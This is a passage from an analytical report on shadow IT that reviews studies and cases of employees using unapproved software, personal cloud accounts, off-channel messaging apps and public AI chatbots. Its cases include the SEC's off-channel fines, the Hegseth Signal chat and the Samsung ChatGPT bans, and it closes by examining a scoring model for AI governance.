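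Both theories assume that people know the rule. Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, studied a professional services firm in the Netherlands with more than 5,000 employees, using 450 survey responses and 32 interviews. Seventeen interviewees were unfamiliar with the firm's policy on outside software. A threat they have never heard of cannot deter them, and they need no excuse for breaking a rule they don't know. Telling this group the rule is the obvious first step, though it may not be enough. Twenty-three interviewees named data leaks as a danger of shadow IT, and two interviewees realised only during the interview that their own tools were probably against the rules.

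Ten of the 32 said they used outside tools because the approved ones lacked a particular function. Eight mentioned habit, five needed to get round an obstacle such as a blocked website, and four said that a client required the tool. Some of their reasoning fits neutralisation theory closely. Five put finishing the work above following the rule, and five took years of trouble-free use as proof that a tool was safe. Six expected the firm's protection to catch anything dangerous. An approved platform could encourage the same belief, because staff who know that the employer monitors some of their activity may assume that it monitors all of it.

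The firm's employees could submit a tool for approval through an online service desk, which checked matters such as the licence and the supplier, but they seldom did. One manager explained that "by approaching IT, you enter a negotiation you need to win". Consultants on long projects could often work on a laptop supplied by the client instead, which made the client responsible for whatever software the project needed. The firm's own records would then show less shadow IT, but the risk had moved to the client. Van Acken and colleagues interviewed nobody from the IT department, so their account of the approval process comes only from people who had to apply to it.

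### Twenty-seven systems after discovery

IT departments often discover shadow systems during a reorganisation or when one breaks down. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, reconstructed what happened next to 27 such systems. They held 35 interviews with 29 people, including developers, users, consultants and IT managers, about systems at 17 organisations based in Germany or Switzerland.

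A firm that finds a system first decides whether to keep using it. If it stops, it may or may not provide a replacement. If it continues, either the IT department takes the system over or the business department keeps it. The researchers looked for the conditions behind each of these four outcomes. The six they considered were technical defects, social defects, how widely the system was used, how important its task was, how strict the firm's IT rules were, and how much the business and IT departments trusted each other. Technical defects included outdated software and poor connections to other systems. Social defects included dependence on one employee or supplier, missing documentation and a poor fit with the task.

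| Outcome | Systems | Defects | Use and task | Rules and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without replacement | 4 | Technical and social in all | Narrow use, unimportant task | Relaxed rules in 3, no trust |
| Replaced | 11 | Technical in all, social in 10 | Narrow use in 9, important task | Mixed rules, trust in 4 |
| Kept under the IT department | 4 | Technical in 1 | Wide use, important task | Strict rules, no trust |
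| Kept under the business department | 8 | Technical in 1 | Narrow use in 6, important task | Relaxed rules, no trust |

All 15 of the systems that firms dropped had technical defects and 14 also had social defects, while none of the 12 systems they kept had social defects. One company that dropped its system, a recycling firm, had installed computers in its trucks to plan routes. They ran on a limited version of Windows that was soon outdated, and the software supplier went bankrupt. The company postponed replacing them because it did not consider the task important enough and a large central system was already on the way.

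How strict a firm's rules were affected who ran the unapproved systems it kept. Two banks each had a widely used system that worked well and supported an important task, and at both banks the business and IT departments distrusted one another. The bank with strict rules moved its market data system to the IT department. At the other bank, the marketing department had bought its own customer database although a central one existed. The rules there were looser, so marketing blocked a takeover by IT and kept developing the database with an outside consultant. The IT department only listed the database in its register of applications.

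Trust was rare, and in all four cases where it existed the firm replaced the system. At an IT services company, an employee had built a planning database whose muddled structure led to serious planning errors. The company had him help build the replacement instead of blaming him. In other cases, a replacement could feel like a hostile takeover. Fürstenau and colleagues suggest this may damage trust further, which could make the next shadow system harder to find.

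The table fits the outcomes almost too neatly. In most cases, one person described a system after its fate was known, and someone whose firm scrapped a system will probably remember its faults better than someone whose firm kept one. The researchers asked for cases that interviewees found critical or revealing, could study only systems that people were willing to discuss, and did not follow the systems over time. They count a forecasting tool among the eight systems that business departments kept, although their appendix describes it as "replaced by more advanced ERP", meaning the firm's central business software.

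The study also did not measure harm before and after discovery. When a firm lets a department keep its system, the software immediately counts as approved, so u falls. Expected harm falls only if the discovery leads somebody to repair the software, restrict access or arrange a back-up. Entering the software in a register improves what the IT department knows but may change nothing else. The market-data system at least gained an owner with a duty to maintain it.

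### Whether approved file sharing replaces the consumer kind

Most of the 27 were programs that employees or consultants had built, or that a department had bought and run itself. A firm cannot take over a SaaS product in the same way, because the provider keeps the code. It can block the product, buy company accounts on it, or offer a competing one. No published study appears to have measured the use of consumer file-sharing or collaboration services before and after an employer introduced an approved one, so the central claim for providing an approved service remains untested for this kind of software.

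Two of the 27 cases come close. At a technology company, skilled users had set up a file service, hidden it in one of the company's data centres and spread it by word of mouth. A large hospital had tried Google Hangouts for conversations between doctors. Both organisations replaced the service after discovering it. Fürstenau and colleagues do not report how many users moved to the replacement, or whether any returned to a consumer product.

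The Dutch firm provides a snapshot of what remains when an approved service is already in place. It had a clear policy against outside storage and, in the researchers' judgement, well-supported storage of its own. Jansen (2023), in *Mental models of Shadow IT*, the master's thesis behind the paper, gives the number of users in each department. Adding the departments together gives these shares of the 450 respondents:

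| Purpose | Used any outside cloud service | Used outside cloud storage |
|---|---|---|
| Client projects | 28% | 21% |
| Other work | 19% | 12% |
| Personal use | 48% | 41% |

About one employee in five had therefore used a service such as Dropbox, Google Drive or WeTransfer for client work. The approved storage had not fully replaced these services. Nobody knows how much of their use it replaced, if any, because the share without it might have been 25% or 60%.

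Jansen suspects habit, since people who keep their own files on Google Drive may use it at work too. But habit alone would not explain why outside storage was almost twice as common on client projects as on other work. Consultants may also have to use whatever service the client uses. If that is the main reason, better internal storage will not help much, and the firm would need an approved way to exchange files with outsiders.

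The figures are rough. They count a person who once sent a file through WeTransfer the same as one who used Dropbox every day. Nine of the 35 support staff reported using outside storage on client projects, which support staff don't work on, so some respondents probably misread the question. The survey went to about 2,000 people, and those who answered may differ from those who did not.

A large employer could run a better test fairly easily by introducing the approved service in some departments several months before others and comparing uploads to consumer services from company laptops in both groups. It would also need an anonymous survey about private devices to check whether the uploads had stopped or moved to those devices.

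### Approved products, private accounts

Buying company accounts on a product that staff already like should make substitution easier, but staff can still use their private accounts on it. Suppose a company adopts Google Drive, and a payroll clerk saves a salary file to her private account so that she can finish it at home. She has used the approved product, but her employer cannot see whom she shares the file with or delete it when she changes jobs. Security companies call the private account a "personal instance" of the product. AI services have the same split between company and personal accounts.

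Such accounts can be harder to control than a wholly unapproved service. A company can block Google Drive if it hasn't adopted it, but once it has, the site must stay open, and a filter based on web addresses lets both approved and unapproved accounts through. The company then needs a control that recognises which account is signed in, or data loss prevention software.

Netskope, which sells cloud monitoring software, reports in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that 60% of insider incidents involve personal cloud accounts. The data come from its customers and cover October 2024 to October 2025. Netskope neither defines an insider incident nor gives a count. It also does not separate personal accounts on products the employer provides from those on other products, so the share of incidents involving each is unknown. Because its software watches cloud traffic, Netskope will find more incidents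 there than in, say, paper files or conversations, and it benefits commercially from a high number.

The figures on ordinary use are probably more reliable, because they count traffic and do not depend on how an incident is defined. In the average organisation, 31% of users upload data to personal cloud apps each month. This share grew by 21% in a year, which implies that it was about 26% before. Traffic to cloud apps through personal accounts stayed about the same. Over that year, the share of organisations with real-time controls on data going to personal apps rose from 70% to 77%.

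Flat traffic alongside more controls doesn't show that the controls failed, because they target sensitive files, and uploads such as holiday photographs break no data rule. Judging the controls would require the number of sensitive uploads before and after a given organisation switched them on. Netskope breaks down the violations that organisations detect in personal apps. Regulated data, such as health or financial records, accounts for 54% of them, intellectual property for 22%, source code for 15%, and passwords and keys for 8%. Only 63% of organisations use data loss prevention for personal apps, so the rest may have similar uploads that nobody records.

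## Personal phones and messaging apps at work

Personal accounts can put company files where the employer can't see them, and personal phones can do the same with whole conversations. Employers began to formally allow private phones for work around 2010, when many staff were already reading work email on them. Bring-your-own-device (BYOD) policies let staff continue under conditions, such as setting a passcode or installing the employer's software. Replacing unapproved use with approved use should be easy here, since employees keep their phones and the employer only adds controls, but permission to use a phone for work does not cover every app on it. American bankers and Defense Department officials did business by text message, WhatsApp or Signal, an encrypted messaging app, even though they had approved channels.

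### What the employer can see and erase

Employers have four main options, which differ in how much of the phone they cover. The details depend on the phone's make and settings.

| Arrangement | What the employer can see | What the employer can erase |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using personal phones for work | Nothing on the personal phone | Nothing |
| Company-owned phone | Installed apps, settings and, if the company routes it through its own network, internet traffic | The whole phone |
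| Personal phone with device management software | Model, software version, security settings and often the list of installed apps | Often the whole phone, including private photos |
| Personal phone with a work container | Work apps and their data | The container only |

Once an employee enrols a phone in device management software, the employer's server can send it commands, for example to require a passcode, install an app, or lock or wipe the phone. The software does not normally let the employer read private texts or look through photos, but employees may not know or believe that. A container is a separate, encrypted area of the phone with its own copies of apps such as email and the calendar. On Android, it is called a "work profile". The employer can stop employees copying text from the container to the rest of the phone, and deletes the container when the employee leaves.

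An employee who fears that her employer will track her apps or wipe her family photos has a reason to refuse device management and forward documents to her private email instead. A container that keeps work data separate from the private side of the phone removes most of that reason, but it also prevents the employer from seeing whether colleagues discuss a deal on WhatsApp on the private side. The employer can't tell from enrolment figures either, because someone who has installed the container can still text a client from outside it. The messaging cases below don't separate fear of the employer's software from other motives, such as convenience.

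An employer that owns a phone doesn't always control which apps staff use on it. The Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the US Department of Defense (DoD), summarises seven earlier reviews in its *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025). One, from 2023, found that parts of the department gave staff unrestricted access to public app stores on department phones. Some also offered messaging apps with known security risks through an app store.

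### Off-channel messages at banks and brokers

American securities rules require firms to keep their business messages so that investigators can read them. Broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, must keep communications relating to their "business as such". Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) notes that this phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and that nobody has defined it. Investment advisers have a similar rule. Firms comply by giving staff email and chat systems that copy every message to an archive. A business message sent any other way is called an "off-channel" communication.

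Suppose a bond salesman uses his own phone to agree on a price with a client by text message. Two years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, demands every message about that bond. The bank searches its archive and hands over the emails, unaware of the text messages. The main harm here is missing evidence, whereas with cloud storage it was leaked files.

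The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, began penalising firms for this in December 2021, starting with JPMorgan. Its staff, including managing directors, had used texts, WhatsApp and personal email for business. JPMorgan's securities business paid the SEC $125 million, and the bank's companies paid the CFTC another $75 million. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms in one day, and the CFTC fined 11 institutions about $710 million.

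The cases continued for more than two years after that. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Nets 26 More Settlements* (2024) lists features the August 2024 cases shared with earlier ones. The practice was long-standing, and people throughout the firms took part, including senior management. The firms' policies prohibited it, but the firms had poor systems for checking compliance, or none at all. The SEC therefore also charged them with failing to supervise their staff.

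The 26 firms in that round admitted the facts, agreed to hire independent compliance consultants and paid a total of $392.75 million, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. Three had reported themselves and paid $5.5 million, $4.5 million and $1.6 million. The other 23 paid an average of about $16.6 million. They may have been larger, so the difference doesn't measure how much self-reporting reduced the penalties. In September 2024 Qatalyst Partners paid nothing. The SEC credited it with reporting itself and making substantial efforts to comply, BenefitsPRO (2024) reported.

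In January 2025, a week before a new administration took office, the SEC charged nine investment advisers and three broker-dealers over off-channel communications. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* (2025) predicted that these cases might be the last. By the SEC's count, it had brought 95 actions with penalties of $2.3 billion since October 2021, an average of about $24 million per action. Compliance Week put combined SEC and CFTC penalties at nearly $3.6 billion, which leaves roughly $1.3 billion for the CFTC if the two counts cover the same period. The number of actions differs from the number of companies, because both agencies often pursued the same bank and one action could name several of its subsidiaries.

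### What firms changed, and where enforcement stands

The compliance consultants reviewed each firm's policies and how it dealt with staff who broke them. Firms also archived messages from more channels. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter from the securities industry's main trade association to the SEC, reports the results of small, informal surveys of the association's members. The firms surveyed used between three and more than 50 outside suppliers to capture email, texts, instant messages and video-call chat. Broker-dealers' storage costs ranged from $80,000 to about $37 million a year. One large firm estimated that its staff spent 42,320 hours a year on retention, not counting time spent supervising the messages' content.

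SIFMA wants looser rules, so it has an interest in high figures, and some of the highest come from a single firm. Even if accurate, its figures cover only the messages that firms capture. Its surveys give no estimate of how many business messages still bypass the archive, so they cannot show whether the fines and the new tools reduced off-channel use. An employer could get a rough estimate by searching archived messages from before and after the change for phrases such as "text me" or "check WhatsApp", although staff who know about the search would avoid those words.

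Capturing more messages can also make the archive less useful, because investigators have more irrelevant material to search. Large firms told SIFMA that they kept 28 million communications on a typical weekday, and 44% of firms had never permanently deleted messages they had decided they didn't need to keep. They worried more about deleting something the SEC might later ask for than about the cost of storing it.

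The SEC has since disowned the campaign. It said in an April 2026 release, reproduced in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), that the 95 cases had identified no direct harm to investors and had rested on a misinterpretation of the law. Industry groups agree. The Investment Company Institute's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026) called the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate". SIFMA's *Modernizing SEC Rules to Reflect Today's Communications Practices* notes that SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda had objected that firms got no credit for good-faith efforts to comply. That criticism does not fit Qatalyst, but it raises a fair question about what a firm can do when it provides an archive, bans everything else and still cannot see what is on its employees' phones.

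The finding of no investor harm is weaker evidence than it seems. The cases were about whether records existed, so the SEC did not need to trace any losses, and nobody can tell what a missing message would have revealed. But the SEC's earlier leadership didn't measure the harm either. Gurbir Grewal, then head of enforcement, argued that recordkeeping failures could compromise a firm's response to a subpoena. This concern is reasonable but doesn't show how often that happened. The SEC therefore fined firms for off-channel use without an estimate of r_out, the harm per unapproved use.

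The rules remained in force after the SEC stopped its sweep. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* (2025) noted that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, had fined Ally the month the article appeared, amid continued scrutiny of recordkeeping. The SEC's spring 2026 agenda included two proposals to change the recordkeeping rules, both labelled "deregulatory". According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), one would clarify or remove the "business as such" test, and as of July the SEC planned to publish both in October.

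SIFMA wants the broker-dealer recordkeeping rule to cover only messages to or from registered persons, the staff licensed to deal in securities. Its members estimated that this would cut the messages they keep by 15% to 45%. If the SEC agreed, a text from an unlicensed assistant to a client about a meeting would no longer break the rule, so the unapproved share of use would fall without any change in what staff do.

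### Signal at the Defense Department

On 15 March 2025, American forces attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. About two hours before the first strike, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, used his personal phone to post aircraft launch times and expected strike times in a Signal group. The group's 19 members were mostly senior officials, but the National Security Advisor had mistakenly added the editor of *The Atlantic*.

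The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reported in December that some details in Hegseth's message matched a classified email the operation's commander had sent about 15 hours earlier. Hegseth said he had judged the information safe to share. The inspector general accepted that he had the authority to declassify it but found that he had broken a separate rule against using a personal device for official business or sending non-public information through an unapproved messaging app. The Houthis did not obtain the message in time to act on it, but the inspector general concluded that sending it had put pilots and the mission at risk. Hegseth's spokesman called the report a "TOTAL exoneration", which Defense One (2025) rejected by quoting the finding that he had broken the rule.

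Hegseth had approved tools available, so a lack of them does not explain this breach. He spent that day in a secure room at his home with several classified communication systems, which he used to talk to the commander's staff. A member of the department team that supplies the Secretary with communications around the clock was with him. The inspector general noted that Hegseth could have used the classified systems to send the same updates to the officials in the Signal group, and did not name a missing alternative as a cause.

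Eight officials said that Hegseth had used Signal on his personal phone for other official business. According to one, he and others used the chats to arrange meetings, answer questions from the media and tell staff to check their official email. The last use suggests that one attraction of the app is that people read it sooner than their email. Another official said that Hegseth had posted the strike details in a second group, which included people from outside the department. The inspector general could not check this because Hegseth's office refused access to the phone.

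The communications team also helped Hegseth use his personal phone from his office. The department bans mobile phones from the Secretary's office suite, so at his request the team kept the phone outside and connected it by cable to a screen, keyboard and mouse. Hegseth said he wanted the system for non-official messages and that it complied with the security rules. Officials removed it by late April 2025, before the inspector general could inspect it.

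Federal law partly remedies the use of unofficial accounts by requiring people to forward a complete copy of the record to an official account within 20 days. This failed here because the app was set to delete the group's messages after a week when Hegseth posted the strike times. Those messages were gone by the time an official took screenshots of his phone on 27 March, so the inspector general had to rely on the transcript that *The Atlantic* had published. A department lawyer blamed Hegseth's busy work and travel schedule for the failure to keep copies, but supplied no documents to support this.

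### When people bypass the approved channel

The other six reviews that the DoD Office of Inspector General summarised involved less senior staff, and several did find that the approved tools were inadequate. During the pandemic, the military's regional commands had to communicate online with foreign armed forces that they would normally have met in person. The department's tools did not meet all the commands' needs, and the foreign partners had technical, cultural and computer-literacy problems using them. The department's acting chief information officer told the inspector general that its systems still do not fully meet the commands' need to exchange unclassified messages securely with coalition partners.

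Banks have a similar problem with clients. A bank can require its own salespeople to use an archived chat system, but it cannot require a client to install it. Some consultants at the Dutch professional services firm used outside tools because their clients insisted. An employer can respond by archiving the app that the other person already uses, which is probably one reason some American firms need so many suppliers. Outsiders' choice of app does not explain the Yemen chat, since its intended members were all American officials whom Hegseth could have reached by other means.

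Employees are sometimes required to use approved systems without being given the means to do so. An Air Force team in Romania that helped move supplies to Ukraine sent official information over public networks from personal devices. The inspector general found that the team's command had provided neither the equipment to use approved systems nor adequate guidance on which information was classified. The inspector general has since closed its recommendation to supply the equipment, which means the command did so, but doesn't report whether the team stopped using personal devices. At the start of the pandemic, some employees working from home used their own laptops and unauthorised video apps because their parts of the department had not prepared for remote work.

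The department allows exceptions, but the procedure is confusing. Staff may use an outside app only for an emergency or critical need, when official means are unavailable, impractical or unreliable, and when the use is in the government's interest. An October 2023 memorandum gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer. The revised March 2025 messaging policy left out that procedure and still implied that the heads of individual parts of the department could approve exceptions themselves. A unit with a real need could easily have asked the wrong person or not asked at all.

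To fix this, the inspector general recommended approved tools that work on phones, support group conversations and have a "user-friendly interface". Such tools should reduce rule-breaking by people who find the current approved tool worse, but they are less likely to deter people who want to avoid a record. In a 2021 investigation, the inspector general found that the director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology unit in the department, had used an unauthorised messaging app and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates said they perceived the purpose as avoiding the freedom of information law and the rules on keeping records. They may have been wrong, but even a well-designed archived channel cannot satisfy users who want to avoid a record.

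Senior users are a further problem because they are often the people who should enforce the rule. A junior banker who gets a text from a managing director will probably answer by text, and a compliance officer may hesitate to report someone so senior. The inspector general's main remedy is tailored training, with a test, for political appointees, generals, admirals and senior civil servants. It expects this training, if followed, to eliminate non-compliance. That seems far too hopeful, because the department sent repeated reminders of its security rules between 2016 and 2023, including one from the previous Secretary of Defense. Hegseth's defence was also that he had the authority to release the information, not that he was unaware of the rule.

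The department does not know how common the practice is. The inspector general recommended a department-wide assessment, but the office responsible for intelligence and security said it could not do one because of privacy concerns and limits on its authority. It offered instead to add two questions to a planned 2027 survey, asking whether leaders and supervisors knew of such use among their staff and whether they had done anything about it. The inspector general rejected this as too late and too limited. Some supervisors may be using the same apps themselves. If the department introduces a better messaging tool before it measures current use, it will not be able to tell how many people switched.

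## Samsung and other employers that banned public chatbots

ChatGPT became available in November 2022 as a free website, and some employers banned it. Employers had little to offer in its place because OpenAI did not sell a business version until August 2023. Staff under these early bans often had no approved chatbot, whereas Defense Department staff who used Signal had approved ways to send the same messages. The early chatbot bans are therefore the closest thing to a test of prohibition without an approved alternative.

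### Samsung, 2023 to 2026

Samsung Electronics barred staff from ChatGPT soon after the chatbot's release, then lifted the restriction on 11 March 2023, according to the news site ForkLog. Within 20 days, three employees in its chip division, Device Solutions, had given ChatGPT confidential material, according to the Economist Korea. The security blogger Dissent (2023) posted a machine translation of that report in *Concerns turned into reality… As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*.

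According to CIO Dive, three Samsung employees entered company information into ChatGPT. One pasted in faulty source code from a program that downloads measurement data and asked for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text and asked for minutes.

Samsung had allowed the chatbot when these disclosures happened, although people often cite them as a warning about shadow AI. The chatbot was a public website without the controls of an approved platform, so in the formula for expected harm, Samsung had moved use from outside to inside without making r_in any lower than r_out. The three disclosures also don't give a rate, because nobody outside Samsung knows how many people in the division used ChatGPT in those 20 days. They don't show that the earlier ban had prevented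 such disclosures either, because an employee who pasted in code during the ban had a good reason not to mention it.

Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, roughly 170 words of English or 340 Korean characters. The limit would have stopped someone from pasting in a whole meeting transcript, but not a password or a customer's identity number. An engineer could still have entered a 40,000-byte program in 40 pieces. The chip division also began developing its own AI, according to a TechRadar article reposted by the Nexa Center, an Italian research centre.

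Samsung introduced the wider ban at the start of May. In a memo that Fortune (2023) quoted, it warned staff that they could be fired for breaking its security policies. It later clarified that the ban was temporary. Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported that the ban covered company devices and internal networks. Samsung asked people who used such tools on their own devices not to enter company information, so on personal phones and laptops it relied on them to comply.

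In November 2023 Samsung presented Gauss, a family of its own models for text, code and images, which its staff were the first to use. By May 2026 the company was also drafting job-specific rules for outside AI tools, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. Kim (2026) reported in *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide* that the DX division opened ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude to its staff on 12 June, after a pilot with 2,500 employees. The chip division already used Claude. It added ChatGPT the same day and planned to add Gemini later in the year, according to TechBriefly (2026). Later in June OpenAI announced that all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea, and DX staff worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, its coding agent.

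ChatGPT Enterprise lets Samsung manage accounts and access, and OpenAI does not by default train its models on what business customers enter. All three of the 2023 disclosures would probably count as ordinary work on this platform. An engineer who pastes faulty code into a managed account and asks for a fix is using the product as intended. Some of the fall in "leaks" will therefore come from reclassifying the same behaviour, although the new label reflects a real change in who may keep and use the data.

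Samsung's history fits the view that a ban can be a useful stopgap until an employer has something safer to offer. But Samsung has published no figures on secret use between 2023 and 2026, so its history can't show how much the ban reduced use. Samsung also explained the rollout in terms of speed and competitiveness, not staff evading the rules.

### Community Bank and the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority

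In the next two cases, staff or contractors used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Community Bank is a lender with 12 branches in Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Its owner, CB Financial Services, had 174 employees at the end of 2025. On 5 May 2026 the bank learned that someone had handled customer information with an unauthorised AI application. Two days later CB Financial Services judged the incident material, meaning important enough that investors should know, and it told the SEC on 11 May. Its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists customer names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth among the information disclosed.

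The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls this the first filing under the SEC's rule on cybersecurity incidents to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool rather than an outside attack. The bank has not named the application or said how many customers were affected. Wilson Sonsini presumes that an employee wanted to work more efficiently, but the filing does not include a motive. Bello and Hastings add that the employee used a personal account and device, and that the bank then blocked unapproved AI sites. Both details need confirmation because neither appears in the two sources they give for the case, the filing and Wilson Sonsini's analysis.

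The bank's rules on AI are also unclear. The word "unauthorised" implies that the application lacked approval, but not that the bank had banned chatbots or that the employee knew of a rule. Two months before the incident, CB Financial Services' annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), described a security programme meant to minimise the impact of "external threats", which included staff training, monitoring of email servers and limits on remote work. The report's sections on risk and cybersecurity don't mention an AI policy or an approved AI tool. The bank may have had either without describing it there, so the case doesn't show that a ban failed or that staff lacked an approved alternative.

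The harm is just as hard to judge. The company said that the incident had not disrupted operations and that it expected no material effect on its finances. In its results for the quarter that included the incident, CB Financial Services (2026) did not mention it or any cost from it. Customers' deposits, excluding brokered deposits, grew by $69.5 million that quarter, but this is weak evidence that customers were unconcerned, because a new programme for business clients brought in $56.5 million of interest-bearing deposits. Legal costs could also come later, since several plaintiffs' law firms had announced investigations. For customers, the main danger is identity fraud, which could happen years after the upload and be difficult to trace to it.

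The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency that helps communities recover from disasters, had a similar incident in 2025. In October it announced that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT between 12 and 15 March. The file had ten columns and more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants to a programme for flood-prone homes, including names, addresses, contact details and some health information. The authority estimated that the upload affected up to 3,000 people, and said it had found no evidence that anyone had made the data public. It described ChatGPT as an unauthorised tool.

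Contractors are a particular problem for both bans and approved platforms. An agency can give its own staff training, a managed account and a monitored laptop, while a contractor who joins for a few months may get none of these and still receive the data. The authority did not say in its announcement which of these the contractor had, or what the contractor wanted ChatGPT to do. If the upload came from a managed laptop, data loss prevention software could have blocked a file full of names and addresses. If it came from the contractor's own computer, sending the contractor fewer columns of data would have been the better safeguard.

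Both organisations are unusual in having reported what happened. An American listed company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident it considers material, and a government agency that loses citizens' data faces similar pressure. A private firm whose employee uploads an internal sales forecast usually faces neither. Public cases therefore over-represent personal data and regulated organisations, and they don't show how common such uploads are.

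### What people do when their employer forbids AI

For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals, most of them in North America, between May 2024 and February 2025. Eight worked for companies that prohibited all generative AI, and five of the eight said they used it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop instead of company devices.

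These people gain more from AI than most office workers do. Many use a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud, which is slow for tasks that a sighted colleague does at a glance. One participant described searching 1,000 lines of code character by character for an error, which could take a whole day. When he pasted the code into ChatGPT, it pointed to missing parentheses on line 998. Others used chatbots to describe diagrams or screenshots that colleagues had sent. Under a ban, they had to risk either dismissal or looking slower than everyone else.

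Five out of eight is a small sample, so even with random selection, the true share among all workers under such bans could plausibly lie anywhere from about 25% to 90%. But Cha and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, specialist mailing lists and referrals, and all 39 participants had used generative AI in some capacity. Sighted office workers with less to gain from generative AI may obey the bans more often. On the other hand, some of the remaining three may not have wanted to admit a breach that could get them fired.

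The study also shows that some people comply with bans. One participant, whose organisation later permitted certain models, described the challenge of "resisting the urge" to use tools that would have helped. The earlier hypothetical, in which half of users obey a ban, could therefore be realistic, but eight participants are too few to confirm it.

Moving to a personal laptop both hides the risk and changes it. To get help with a piece of code, the developer must get it onto the laptop, perhaps by emailing it to a private address or retyping it. This inconvenience may limit how much company material leaves, but each transfer can also leave a copy on a machine the employer can't patch or wipe, in addition to the one the chatbot provider receives. Whether r_out rises under a ban depends on which effect is larger, and Cha and colleagues did not ask participants how much material they moved.

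These workers can still have a reason to use other tools when their employer provides its own. One participant's company had built an internal version of ChatGPT, but he could not use it because it did not work with his screen reader. A company dashboard would still count him as having access to the approved tool. Another participant had permission to use AI but described that use in "quite generic" terms, fearing that the full details would lead the company to restrict it.

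### What Netskope's figures on blocked apps can show

The best evidence that blocking works comes from Netskope. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the number of generative AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600, but the number that staff used in the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Netskope attributes the small increase to policies that block unwanted apps, which 90% of organisations have.

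The comparison between these two growth rates is weaker than it looks because the first measures the size of Netskope's catalogue. Most of the new entries are probably specialised products that few workers have heard of, so there is no reason to expect an office to use five times as many apps because five times as many exist. Use of AI is also concentrated in a few products. Staff used ChatGPT in 77% of organisations, Gemini in 69% and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 52%. An organisation that blocked nothing might have gone from six apps to eight because people settled on the well-known ones.

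Netskope's count of blocked apps is less prominent but is better evidence for blocking. The average organisation actively blocks ten AI apps, and Netskope counts a block as active only if it stops someone who is trying to use the app. If the blocked apps and the used apps do not overlap, staff tried about 18 apps and could use eight. The blocks therefore prevented some connections from the devices and networks that Netskope monitors.

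The blocked person may have given up, switched to a permitted app or picked up her phone. Netskope can detect a switch to a permitted app, but not app use on a phone that does not connect through its software.

The apps that organisations block most also differ from the ones Samsung banned. 45% of organisations block ZeroGPT, which tries to detect whether AI wrote a text, and 43% block DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. A worker who can't open DeepSeek can often use ChatGPT or Gemini instead, so she has little reason to get round the block. The average organisation in the data blocked some apps and allowed others, which is close to enforcing an approved list. The figures are therefore better evidence for blocking some apps while providing others than for banning chatbots outright.

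Netskope also reports that the 1% of organisations with the most apps went from 47 apps to 89, and attributes this to laxer controls. The comparison is suggestive, but these organisations may be larger or may include many software developers, who would try more tools under any policy. The number of apps is also a poor measure of use, because a company could send much more text to the same number of apps. In the average organisation, the number of users tripled and monthly prompts rose from 3,000 to 18,000, while nearly half of users still had personal accounts.

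Netskope could use data it already collects to check whether people use permitted AI apps more than usual in the hour after a blocked attempt. A sharp rise would suggest that they switched to permitted apps, while no rise could mean that they gave up or moved to their phones.

### A governance model that assumes its result

Netskope's conclusion contradicts that of the Bello and Hastings model, in which prohibition barely changes the risk. The model's equations show how that result arises. Prohibition is the lowest of five levels of governance, and "optimized" is the highest. Coverage, T, is the share of the model's seven families of technical control that are active:

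T = active control families / 7

They then estimate how much of the existing guidance on AI risk an employer can enforce when staff use personal accounts. The guidance assumes that the organisation owns the AI system, so they multiply its coverage on paper by a factor α, which they set at 0.25. The starting gap is

G₀ = 1 − α × (risks covered on paper / all risks)

This comes to about 0.77, so an employer can enforce only about 23% of the guidance. Controls then close up to 90% of the gap:

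G = G₀ × (1 − 0.90 × T)

With no active controls at Level 1, T is zero and G equals G₀. The rest of the ladder follows from the same equation.

| Level | Active control families | T | Gap, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 | 1 | 0.08 |

The final score, on a scale from 1 to 5, combines three parts:

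Score = 1 + 4 × (0.40 × M + 0.30 × (1 − G) + 0.30 × T)

M is the average reduction in three modelled outcomes: the risk of data leaving, the time to detect an incident and the number of ways an attacker could get in. Only technical controls reduce these, so M is also zero under prohibition. The score is then 1 + 4 × 0.30 × 0.23, or about 1.3, close to the minimum. None of the equations include employees' behaviour, so prohibition would still score 1.3 if every employee obeyed the ban and stopped using AI.

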